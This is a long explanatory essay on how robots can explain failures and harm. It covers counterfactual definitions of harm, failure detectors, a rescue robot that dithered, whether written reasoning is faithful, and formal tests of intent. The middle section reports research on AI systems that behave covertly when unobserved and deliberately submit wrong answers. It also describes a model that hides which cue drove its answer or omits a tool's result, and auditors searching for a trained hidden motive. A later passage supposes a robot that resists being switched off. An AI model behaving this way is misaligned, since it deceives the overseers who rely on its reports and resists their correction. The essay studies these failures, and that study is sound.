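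The default level also matters. Beckers and colleagues discuss a woman who breaks a drowning person's arm while pulling them out of a river. Even if a gentler rescue was possible, they find it defensible to set the default at drowning, since getting out alive was all that mattered. Such a low default would be harder to defend for the patient, who was safe in bed before the robot picked her up.

Harm can also have a second cause that would have produced it without the first. Suppose the loose strap would have given way a few seconds later and caused the same bruise. Simply comparing the stop with continuing to lift then shows no harm, because the patient would have slipped anyway. Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by holding some facts as they actually were. The strap did not give way, so they ask what would have happened if the robot had kept lifting and the strap had held. The patient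 would not have been bruised, so the stop harmed her. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by measuring only the direct effect of the stop, but they leave the user to decide when to do so. The technician needs to know about both the stop and the strap, because repairing only one would leave patients at risk from the other.

Holding facts fixed can make someone count as having caused harm they could not have prevented. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who doesn't swim out to a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier, but a second one would have killed him if the officer had attempted a rescue. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer harmed the soldier, although nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. Richens and colleagues also object that the definition counts an action as harmful if any available alternative would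 have been better. An engineer can nearly always think of a gentler way for a robot to lift somebody, so by that standard most lifts that end in a bruise would count as harm by the robot.

Neither definition gives a single correct answer for the bruise, but the robot can explain its decision without one. It can say that stopping left the patient worse off than lowering her slowly would have, and that carrying on might have injured both her and the nurse. Whether anyone intended the harm is a separate question.

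### Finding what would have prevented the failure

Both definitions assume an existing causal model, a description of what affects what, and how. For a real robot, somebody has to write this model or the robot has to learn it.

*Why did I fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) presents a way for robots to explain their failures. A program learned a causal Bayesian network from simulated attempts at two tasks, stacking cubes and dropping spheres into a container. The network is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with probabilities that show how strongly each cause matters. When the real robot fails, the program starts from the failed state and tries changes to it, smallest first, until it reaches a state for which the network predicts success. The explanation is the difference between the two states. For example, a robot whose tower has collapsed can report that it placed the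 upper cube too high and too far to the right.

The models learned in simulation reached 70% accuracy for the cubes and 72% for the spheres when transferred to reality. These figures measure the accuracy of the causal models, not the explanations, but errors in a model carry over to the explanations. If the network wrongly predicts success for the neighbouring state, the robot will recommend a change that would not have helped.

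A failure can also result from a mistake made several steps earlier. *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022) extends the method to causal links across several actions, so that the explanation can include such a mistake. If the lifting robot had fitted the sling badly a minute before the nurse walked in, an explanation of the stop alone would leave that out. The extended method also uses the model before each action to predict whether the action will succeed and, if not, to look for a correction.

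For the lift, such a program might find that the patient would have stayed in place if the robot had braked half as hard. The technician could use that answer. But the program can only vary what the model contains, so if the model omits strap tension, the search will attribute the slip to the braking, the patient's posture or her weight, whichever needs the smallest change. "You would not have slipped if you had weighed 5 kg less" might be correct, but it would be a bad explanation to give a patient. The engineers would have to mark which variables the robot or the staff can change, and limit the search to those.

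This method also falls short of what the definitions of harm require. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* sorts explanation methods by the "ladder of causation", whose rungs are seeing regularities, predicting the effects of actions, and imagining what would have happened in a past case had something been different. It places the method of Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro on the middle rung. The robot can say that gentle braking generally keeps patients who lean this way in the sling. To say that gentle braking would have kept this patient in the sling, as the harm formula requires, it would also have to account for everything known about her lift, including that she slipped.

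### When the robot and the person disagree about the room

Instead of learning a causal model, engineers can give the robot's records to a language model and ask it what went wrong. REFLECT, from 2023, was an early system of this kind. According to *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025), REFLECT summarised the robot's experience at several levels of detail for each sub-goal, and a language model used the summaries to judge whether something had failed. *FailSafe* criticises the corrections that such systems produce. For example, an instruction to move the gripper left until it lines up with a cube doesn't specify how far to move it. "Brake more gently" would have the same defect. Summaries also can't contain what the sensors missed, so a language model that reads about a nurse, a stop and a slip may leave out the strap and still produce a convincing explanation.

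People in the room may know about the strap. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use what people know by comparing it with what the robot has stored. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. It stores a list of the kinds of object it can recognise, a model of the objects that it currently locates, and a model of its actions with the preconditions for each. The user asks why it can't do something, and a language model searches these stores in turn:

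1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
2. Can it in fact do what the user asks? If so, it says that nothing is stopping it.
3. Does it currently locate the object?
4. Is a precondition missing? If the action appears neither among the available actions nor among the blocked ones, the robot says that nobody has trained it to do this.

The robot gives the first mismatch as its explanation. For example, if its model wrongly lists a microwave as closed, it says it can't put a mug inside because the microwave is closed. The user can reply that the microwave is open, and the program corrects the model. The robot doesn't need a full description of what the user believes, because the user's question shows which belief is relevant.

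Besch and colleagues tested the explanations on a digital twin, a software copy of the robot, using photographs of kitchens, living rooms and offices. They wrote down the expected answer for each test case and ran each case three times:

| What the robot had to do | Cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the object was in its model | 13 | 100% |
| Name the missing precondition | 11 | 78.8% |
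| Name the missing precondition, with a dictionary of unusual terms | 11 | 92.4% |
| Suggest how to move the wheelchair to find an object, or say that it isn't there | 16 | 78.1% |

The dictionary helped because some of the robot's labels were not ordinary English. The label for a kitchen cabinet, for example, was the name of an Ikea product, which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as meaning a bag.

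The percentages measure how often the robot's answer matched the expected one. They don't measure whether users understood the answers, because there was no user study, or how often the robot could explain an injury, because nobody was hurt in the test cases. Each percentage is the average of marks given by one author and by the language model that wrote the answers. The two markers agreed closely, but the samples are small, and a robot that scores 100% on 13 cases could still make a fair number of errors in everyday use. The comparison with a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images, is more informative. Besch and colleagues gave it the photographs without the robot's stored models, and its accuracy was considerably lower in every test. A photograph may show that the microwave is open, but not that the robot's software lists it as closed.

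For the lifting robot, this kind of comparison could produce a true explanation of something it never sensed. If the nurse asks why it didn't react to the loose strap, the robot can search its models, find no entry for the strap's condition, and answer that it has no information about straps. But the method only works if someone has noticed the strap and asks about it. If a person's correction overwrites the robot's old belief, the program should keep a copy, because after an accident the wrong belief is part of the explanation.

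### Detecting that something went wrong

A robot can explain a failure without waiting for a complaint only if its software detects the failure. Several groups have trained vision-language models to detect failures. They mostly create the examples of failure artificially, because robot datasets consist largely of successes.

In *Guardian* (2025), Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues built a dataset of more than 36,000 examples of success and failure by altering successful recordings and plans, and used most of the examples for training. Their model takes images from before and after each step, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. Lin and colleagues shifted or rotated a simulated arm's target position, or made the arm freeze, while it handled cubes. In *I-FailSense* (2025), Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues paired recordings of successful actions with the wrong instruction, such as "lift the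 blue block" for a robot lifting a red one.

| System | What it had to judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Whether a step succeeded, in three sets of real recordings | 77% to 86% |
| Guardian | Whether a plan was correct, in two sets | 70% and 89% |
| FailSafe | Whether a simulated arm was failing | 91% |
| FailSafe | Which type of failure it was, if any | 84% |
| I-FailSense | Whether the action matched the instruction | 90% in simulation, 74% in real recordings |

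Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. In the FailSafe test, a model that always answered "no failure" scored 24%, so about three quarters of the cases must have been failures, and a program that always answered "failure" would have scored 76%. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, scored 70%. Naming the type of failure was a better test of diagnosis, and GPT-4o scored only 20% on it, compared with 84% for the specially trained model.

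On real recordings, I-FailSense did no better than a general model without special training, which reached 75%. When Pacaud and colleagues ran the released version on the three sets of real recordings they used to test Guardian, it judged steps with between 43% and 53% accuracy, about the same as chance. A detector that works in one laboratory may fail in another, and the differences between laboratories and hospital rooms are even larger.

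Of the three, only FailSafe's test scored the diagnosis. I-FailSense gives only a verdict, and Guardian writes its reasons, but the benchmarks score only whether its verdict is right. One of Pacaud and colleagues' experiments gives indirect evidence about the reasons. A real robot had to put food in a box while people moved or swapped the objects. It succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts without a detector, in 13 with a trained detector that gave only verdicts, and in 15 when the detector also wrote out its reasoning for the planner to use. Most of the improvement came with the verdict. Writing the reasoning also lengthened each check from 0.7 seconds to about 4.3, which is acceptable for packing food but too slow when a patient is slipping.

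The failures in these tests were mostly missed grasps, dropped or misplaced objects, wrong objects and badly ordered plans, and none was an injury. Detecting these failures is different from detecting harm. A detector that compares images from before and after would report success if the robot bruised the patient's arm while moving her into the chair, and failure if it stopped halfway without hurting her. To detect the bruise, the system would need training examples of people in pain or in dangerous positions, which engineers can't produce by altering recordings of cubes. For now, the patient is best able to detect her own injury, so the robot needs some way to accept her report.

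### The robot that saved neither

A robot's failure to help is hardest to explain when the robot had the means to help and a rule requiring it to. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a small wheeled robot, A, that could predict danger to others. Every half second, a program simulated about 30 of A's possible next actions and their effects on A and nearby robots up to 10 seconds ahead. If all the actions were equally safe for the other robots, A took a safe route to its goal. Otherwise, it took the action that was least dangerous for them.

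The danger was a "hole", a square marked out in the arena, and a second robot, H, played a person who could not see it. When H headed for the hole, A drove into its path and made it turn away. This worked in every run. Then the researchers added another stand-in for a person, H2, at the same distance from the hole, and ran the experiment 33 times:

- In 16 runs, A saved one of the two.
- In 3 runs, it saved both.
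- In 14 runs, it saved neither.

A had enough time to save one of the two robots. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield (2014) explains that the videos showed A start towards one robot, almost immediately detect the danger to the other, and turn round. This behaviour, which he called dithering, lost enough time for both robots to reach the hole. The team had deliberately given A no rule for choosing between two people, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule.

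A true explanation of those 14 failures would be something like, "I recalculated the danger every half second. I had no rule for choosing between two people in equal danger or for finishing a rescue once I had started it, so I kept switching until it was too late to save either." It would be easy to give a false explanation instead, such as "I could not decide whose life mattered more," which sounds thoughtful even though the software compared danger scores, not the worth of lives. Winfield admitted in reply to a reader that saying the robot changed its mind had been too anthropomorphic.

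Someone reading a decision trace one step at a time would miss this. Each entry would show that somebody was in danger and that A chose the action with the best predicted result. Every entry could be correct without explaining why two robots ended up in the hole. The explanation lies in the sequence, so a program that looks up the reason for a single action, as in the methods for explaining a stop, would also have to search the trace for repeated reversals.

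When A saved H and not H2, it did so by chance. The robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so A sometimes detected danger to one of them half a second earlier and went to that one. It would be false to explain this as a preference for H.

Whether A harmed the two robots by dithering again depends on the default we compare it with. Richens and colleagues contrast a passing bystander who doesn't treat a patient with a doctor who fails in a duty to do so. The bystander fails to benefit the patient, because we expect a bystander not to treat her. We compare the doctor's inaction with the treatment he should have given. If A is like the bystander, it harmed nobody, since both robots would have reached the hole without it. If A is like the doctor, because its designers built it to rescue people, we compare it with a robot that picks one of the two at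 random and keeps going, which would have given each an even chance of rescue. If safety counts as 1 and the hole as 0, the dithering did each of them an expected harm of 0.5, even though A could not have counted on saving both.

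## Does the explanation give the robot's real reasons?

The false story about the rescue robot's agonising choice fits what people saw on the videos, but an explanation is faithful only if the factors it names produced the action. Listeners can't tell from the explanation alone whether they did. Sakai and Nagai observe that people accept joint pain as a basis for diagnosing influenza because it agrees with their own judgement. The same people would reject a scraped knee, even if the program had relied on it.

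### How a fluent explanation can be false

Sometimes a language model writes the explanation after the event. Suppose the lifting robot's software gives the model a few log entries (a nurse at 0.4 m, a stop, a patient in a sling) and prompts it to write a sentence for the patient. The model writes "I stopped to protect the nurse" because that fits the entries. The model was not involved in the decision, and it would probably write the same sentence even if a brake fault had stopped the arm.

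A learned policy may not contain reasons that anyone could look up. According to Sakai and Nagai, a robot trained by reinforcement learning can explain only that its action should maximise its total reward. The same explanation would apply if the robot had kept lifting, and the patient would learn nothing about the nurse from it.

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before they move, but this text may not give the real reasons for the movement. The part of the model that produces the movements also receives the camera image and the instruction, so it can work from those without using the text. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot selected its action, from functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance but may not be faithful.

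An explanation read from the decision trace avoids these problems, because the safety controller acted on the same entries. It can still be wrong about the world, as when a scanner mistakes a curtain for a nurse. It can also include claims that the trace doesn't support. In the building-site example of Xu and colleagues, a worker asks whether the forklift caused the robot's poor visibility, and the robot says yes. The active constraint shows only that visibility fell below the limit, so the robot's answer is a guess unless it also stored what was blocking its view.

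The opposite error is possible too. The nurse may really have been 0.4 m away, while the learned policy stopped for something else.

### Experiments on text models

Much of the research on written reasoning concerns language models that produce only text. These models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes 2025 experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from its reasoning, and less often when they added such remarks, so the text did influence its behaviour. But the article also describes a model that listed all ten correct answers in its reasoning and then submitted only five answers, two of which it had changed to wrong ones.

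A model's output can also omit the factor that mattered most. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from their company, Anthropic, for a random odd number, and it always gave one. After they added a line to its background instructions showing that even numbers earned a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They call this behaviour brittle, but someone reading only the output would not have known what caused it.

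In another experiment, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and a software tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. A user would naturally assume that the number came from the tool. A robot that did the same could say it was relying on its scanner when it was acting on an estimate it had made before the scan.

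Written reasoning is more trustworthy when a model can't solve the problem without it, because the decisive steps then have to appear in the text. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Emmons and colleagues, who forced a wrong step into a model's reasoning and found that the final answer followed it. Written reasoning becomes a weaker safeguard as models get better at solving problems without it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

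### Robots that write before they move

A robot may not need to write anything in order to close its gripper around a cup. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm and writes a short text before every ten steps of movement. About four fifths of the texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. During the next ten steps:

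- In 9.0% of cases, the gripper's fingers moved in the stated direction.
- In 14.9%, they moved in the opposite direction.
- In 76.1%, they did not move by more than 2 mm.

The last figure may exaggerate the problem, since the text can refer to a grasp that comes later. But that doesn't explain why the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened after texts about releasing an object.

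Karnik and colleagues also replaced the texts. Over 100 runs, the arm succeeded in 86% with its own text, 89% with a correct one, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the test could not rule out effects of up to about 10 percentage points.

Trinh and colleagues found a clearer effect in the same model by changing which object the text named. They used ten simulated tasks in a single scene, where only the words determine what the robot should do. A program replaced the name of each object with another, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". It did this in the instruction, in the robot's reasoning or in both, with 600 runs for each combination:

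| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Wrong object | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

The last two rows share the same wrong instructions and starting positions, so the correct reasoning must have influenced the movements. But success was still 38 points below normal, so the reasoning did not fully correct the movements. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points.

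These results are compatible with those of Karnik and colleagues if the arm uses the text to select an object and the camera image to decide when to close the gripper. In three other sets of tasks, where the words matter less, wrong names in the reasoning lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points, an effect that could easily go undetected in 100 runs. A lifting robot built this way might correctly report whom it is going to lift but not why it stopped.

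Text seems to have more influence on what Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, plans to do. In one scene, it planned to drive through a left turn because, according to its text, the light was green. The green light was for traffic going straight, and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When Karnik and colleagues substituted a text that mentioned the arrow, the planned path slowed towards a stop. They also built a program that steers the model away from mistakes as it writes. In 300 difficult simulated scenes, the program reduced the share with a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%.

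Alpamayo 1.5 did badly with rare dangers. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. They then counted how often a driving model both identified the hazard in its text and changed its path accordingly. Four models, including Alpamayo 1.5, did so in only three to five scenes each (4.5% to 7.6%). One of the other models generated text saying that it should slow down, but it sped up.

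The best of the four was a model that Foutter and colleagues had trained to keep its reasoning and driving consistent. It changed its path appropriately in about 21 scenes, but its text matched the change in only 5 of them. If its text and path had been unrelated, about 4 would have matched by chance. The figures are rough, because the models had never seen AI-generated images and another AI model judged the answers.

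The robot experiments confirm the finding from text models that written reasoning can misstate what produced an action. The percentages from text models don't apply to robots, because a robot's movement depends on images as well as words, and how much the words matter varies between models. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of another robot model, GraspVLA, in which researchers paired the reasoning for one task with the instruction for another. The robot completed the task in the reasoning 94% of the time and never completed the task in the instruction. A developer therefore has to test each robot to find out how closely its actions follow its written reasoning.

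### Testing an explanation

The most direct test is to change the factor that the explanation names and see whether the action changes. Suppose the lifting robot runs on a learned policy, and a language model explains the stop with "The nurse was too close." The technician rebuilds the scene with one mannequin in the sling and another in place of the nurse. A raised bed rail also stood near the arm, so she varies both and runs each combination 20 times. These results are invented:

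| Distance to "nurse" | Bed rail | Runs in which the robot stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | Raised | 20 |
| 1.5 m | Raised | 19 |
| 0.4 m | Lowered | 1 |
| 1.5 m | Lowered | 0 |

Moving the "nurse" made almost no difference, but lowering the rail nearly always let the lift continue. The explanation was false, even though the nurse had been too close. If the technician had varied only the distance, she would have learned that the explanation was wrong but not what the real cause was.

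The last row helps prevent a different mistake. If the nurse and the rail were each enough to stop the robot, changing only one would make no difference, and both would look irrelevant. The technician would have to change both to find the cause.

Replaying the record is cheaper and needs no mannequins. The technician feeds the stored sensor data into the same version of the software and checks that it produces the same stop. Then she edits one input at a time. Trinh and colleagues could attribute any change to their edits because their simulation repeated its runs exactly. Replaying a physical robot's decision would also require any random numbers its software had drawn.

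A replay is valid only up to the first changed action. If the robot stopped the lift but the edited version continues it, the data recorded after that moment still show the patient in a stopped sling, so they can't show what would have happened to her.

She can also have the language model explain the same record several times and check whether the explanations contradict one another, since contradictory explanations of the same stop cannot all be faithful. Karnik and colleagues sampled six texts from the driving model for each scene and found that the texts contradicted one another in some scenes.

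If a robot writes its reasoning before it moves, a developer can test whether the later steps affect its action. The test described in *Fast ECoT* (2025) makes the robot act after only the first few steps and compares that action with the one it takes after all of them. If the two are the same, the later steps did not produce the action. *Fast ECoT* also found that actions generally depended less on the reasoning when the reasoning was out of sync with the robot's movements.

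A tester who plants a fault knows beforehand what the real reason for the robot's decision will be. For example, the technician could adjust the scanner to read 10 cm short, so that the robot stops the lift when a nurse is 0.55 m away. "My sensor measured 0.45 m" would then be a faithful explanation, even though the robot can't tell that the reading is wrong, while "The patient was moving" would be unfaithful. The test with the rigged arithmetic tool worked the same way.

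Researchers can also use planted errors to train an automatic checker. Foutter and colleagues inserted contradictions into some of the reasoning texts they used to train a program that compares the camera image, the steps of the reasoning and the planned path. On new examples, its accuracy in detecting whether two of these were consistent was 87%, with equal weight given to consistent and inconsistent pairs. The researchers point out that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model can write consistent reasoning and still compute the movement in a different way.

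One remedy is to use the robot's written plan to choose its actions. *Do What You Say* (Karnik et al., 2025) addresses the gap between such a plan and the physical outcome of the robot's actions. It describes a method that selects candidate actions that follow the plan. The plan then helps determine how the robot moves, although the reasons given for the plan may still be false.

### Translating internal activity into words

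Researchers can try to read a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally, instead of relying on what it writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the better the description scores.

This training does not require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers tested some of them by editing the text and checking whether the model's answers changed. In the odd-number experiment, the descriptions mentioned that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the edit had more effect than a random change, so the descriptions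 had captured something that influenced the answer. A similar edit to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

The descriptions also include made-up details, such as quotations that aren't in the text the model was reading. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that these are easy to catch by checking the text, but false claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to detect. The company's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. In one test, they trained a model to have a hidden motive and had an auditor look for it. The auditor found the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions, compared with less than 3% without them.

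Another tool, the J-lens, picks out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented a version in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts used in a model's reasoning. On 3 December, Lindsey wrote that reading models' outputs and written reasoning may become less effective at catching problems, and that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. He added that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

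Anthropic developed these tools for language models, so someone would still have to show that they work on the part of a robot's network that produces movement. The description method is also slow, because it generates hundreds of word fragments for every activation it reads. It might help a technician investigate a stop afterwards, but it could not keep up with a robot that makes many decisions a second.

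### When a simple explanation becomes deceptive

Even a robot that could give a complete and faithful explanation would have to shorten it. Sakai and Nagai argue that the full details of a robot's actions would far exceed what a user could take in. For a frightened patient hanging in a sling, "Someone came too close, so I stopped" is enough. She does not need the scanner reading, the braking force or the priority order of the constraints. Because panic could make her slip further, a designer might be tempted to let the robot say whatever calms her.

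The objection to this rests on what Sakai and Nagai describe as common beliefs, which change with experience, that a robot will not lie and that its knowledge is always correct. A patient who holds these beliefs is unlikely to look for an error and has few means of finding one. Explanations can also be used to persuade or distract, and a hospital worried about a complaint has a motive to use them that way.

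The test of changing the named factor also helps to separate simplifying from deceiving. With the original rule-based robot, "Someone came too close, so I stopped" passes, because the robot would have continued the lift if the nurse had not come close. "I stopped to keep you safe" fails, because the constraint protected the nurse and the patient's safety played no part in the decision. The second explanation is false and, though more comforting, no simpler than the first.

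A true sentence can also deceive through what it leaves out. Suppose the robot stops abruptly in three lifts out of ten. If it explains one stop by saying only "someone came too close", the patient may think such stops are rare and accept another lift she would otherwise refuse. A simplified explanation should therefore keep anything that could change the listener's decision. The robot can leave out the 0.4 m figure, but if the patient asks whether it could stop suddenly again, it should tell her that no rule protects her from this.

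The robot can still comfort her without giving a reason. It can say, "I have stopped, and the nurse is here," and leave the explanation until she is back in bed.

It is harder to decide what a robot should tell a patient with dementia who asks the same question every few minutes and is distressed by the true answer each time. A soothing untruth interferes less with her choices if someone else makes decisions about her care. But that person needs to know the robot's real reasons, and a robot that stored only the soothing explanation would deceive them too.

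## How can intended harm be told from an accident?

Suppose two lifting robots each stop with a nurse 0.4 m away and a patient hanging in the sling, and each patient slips and bruises an arm. The first robot stopped to avoid hitting the nurse with its arm. The second stopped because someone had tampered with it so that it stops when a patient is likely to slip. The counterfactual definition of harm gives the same result for both bruises because it ignores purpose. But an explanation of the second bruise that didn't mention the purpose of the stop would leave out the main point.

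Purpose also matters in law. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". They observe that when a law penalises an unintentional offence, it almost always punishes the intentional version too, usually with the heaviest penalty available for that harm.

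### Four kinds of harm

An agent, here, is whatever selected the action, whether a person or a program. The bruise could belong to any of four categories:

- **Intended harm** is harm that the agent acted in order to bring about, as a goal or as a means to one. The tampered robot's bruise is an example.
- A **foreseen side effect** is harm that the agent predicted but did not act in order to bring about. The planner predicts the slip, and the robot stops anyway to spare the nurse.
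- **Negligence** is harm that reasonable care in design or use would have prevented, though nobody aimed at it. The engineers never tested a dead stop with somebody in the sling.
- An **accident** is harm that nobody intended or foresaw, and that no lack of care explains. A sound, recently inspected strap breaks.

The same bruise can be both a foreseen side effect of the robot's decision and a result of the engineers' negligence, if the planner predicted the slip and the engineers could easily have given the robot a gentler way to stop.

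The law can treat harm as "indirectly" intended when a person didn't need it to happen but it was almost certain to result from their action. For example, someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it doesn't need the passengers to die, but their deaths are almost certain. The formal tests below cover only direct intent, so they would class those deaths as a side effect.

### Making the outcome certain

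*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for direct intent. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

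The test separates side effects from aims. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would not light the fire, so he intended to get the money.

One of their examples is a robot surgeon that removes brain tumours. A patient has a low chance of surviving the operation and no chance without it. The robot operates and the patient dies. To see how the test works, suppose the chance of survival was 20%, and the robot's software scores survival as 1 and death as 0. Operating is then worth 0.2 on average, and not operating is worth 0. If death were guaranteed without the operation, not operating would still be worth 0 and the robot would still operate, so it did not intend the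 death. If survival were guaranteed without the operation, not operating would be worth 1 and the robot would not operate. It therefore operated to save the patient, even though the operation caused the death.

In the case of the bruised patient, suppose the lifting robot's planner assigns −10 to an injured nurse, −2 to a bruised patient and 1 to a completed lift. It predicts that carrying on will complete the lift but injure the nurse. In the tampered robot, somebody has changed the bruise's value to 5 and the nurse's injury to 0. These figures are invented.

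| | Original robot | Tampered robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping, which bruises the patient | −2 | 5 |
| Carrying on | −9 | 1 |
| Carrying on, if this were certain to bruise the patient too | −11 | 6 |
| Carrying on, if the nurse were certain to be safe | 1 | 1 |
| Intended outcome of stopping | The nurse's safety | The bruise |

For the original robot, carrying on would be even worse if it were guaranteed to cause a bruise, so the bruise was not the reason for stopping. The planner had predicted the bruise, which makes it a foreseen side effect. For the tampered robot, carrying on would be better than stopping if it were guaranteed to cause a bruise. Both robots made the same movement, so watching them would not reveal this difference.

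Ward and colleagues refine the test for agents with several reasons. A donor might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax, even if no single reason would be enough. Guaranteeing just one of these benefits would not change her choice. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make another action just as good. The donor also receives the charity's newsletter, but it is not in that set.

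A robot intends the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, work the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished, because it could skip any of these steps if it were certain to get the coffee without that step. A lifting robot that pinned a nurse's arm in order to finish a lift would therefore have intended to pin her arm, even though its goal was harmless.

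The agent's beliefs also matter. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. Likewise, if a faulty load sensor makes the robot's software treat the sling as empty, the robot cannot have stopped in order to bruise the patient, because its model contains no patient.

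### An earlier definition

Ward and colleagues built on the two-step definition of intention in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). First, an agent intends to affect a variable, such as whether a patient lives, if some alternative action would be at least as good were that variable fixed at the value the chosen action gives it. Second, of the values the agent thinks possible for that variable, it intends the one it would like best.

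This works for a doctor who removes part of a cancerous lung because nothing else can save the patient, who then dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, and the best possible outcome was survival, so the doctor did not intend the death.

The word "best" in the earlier definition causes a problem. Ward and colleagues describe an algorithm that recommends videos and scores points when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its highest score, although it can't make anyone fall asleep. By the earlier definition, the algorithm intends only the case in which the user "watches" while asleep. The definition leaves out the outcome for which the algorithm chose the video, which is that the user watches while awake.

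The same thing can happen with the lift. Suppose the arm might hit the nurse, she might stand there unhurt, or a colleague might happen to call her away, which would be best because the lift could then resume at once. The robot stops, and she stands there unhurt. By the earlier definition, the robot intended a colleague to call her away, whereas Ward and colleagues' definition sensibly implies that it intended her to stay unhurt in the cases where stopping made the difference. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed that their wording was awkward when chance plays a part, and they say that somebody who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win the jackpot rather than intends to.

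A different problem with both definitions is that the answer can depend on how someone writes the model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the side track. If the model has separate variables for "the trolley hits him" and "he dies", the person who pulled the lever intended the collision but not the death. If the model contains only "he dies", the person intended the death.

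The lifting robot might swing the patient against the bed rail to stop its arm before it reaches the nurse. An engineer who models "the patient touches the rail" and "the patient is bruised" as separate variables will find that the robot intended only the contact, while one who uses a single variable for both will find that it intended the bruise. A manufacturer could therefore avoid a finding of intended harm by adding a variable, so anyone who reports a verdict on intent should also publish the model behind it.

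### Testing for intent without reading the software

These definitions require the agent's values and beliefs, which a technician can't read off a learned policy.

Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version based only on behaviour. The tester makes an outcome certain and watches whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which a trained program runs through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put it directly in front of the program, the program ran past it to the end of the level, so collecting the coin was not its aim. A program trained with coins in many places did change course, so it passes the test for intending to collect the coin.

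A technician could do something similar with the lift by putting a solid barrier between the arm and the nurse. If the robot predicts collisions, it should now keep lifting, which would show that it had stopped earlier to protect her. The original rule-based controller would still stop, because she is still 0.4 m away. By this test, the controller did not intend to protect her, although its engineers did. To check for tampering, the technician could place a mannequin in the sling in an already slipped position. A robot that stops in order to make patients slip would then have no reason to stop.

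The behavioural version is guaranteed to agree with the original definition only if the agent adapts perfectly to every change and deviates from its usual behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems don't meet this standard, and the test can give odd results. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it complied, but it refused when they added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. A technician using the barrier could draw a wrong conclusion in the same way, for instance if its surface confused the scanner and the robot carried on because it no longer detected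 anyone.

### Scope of agency and the intention quotient

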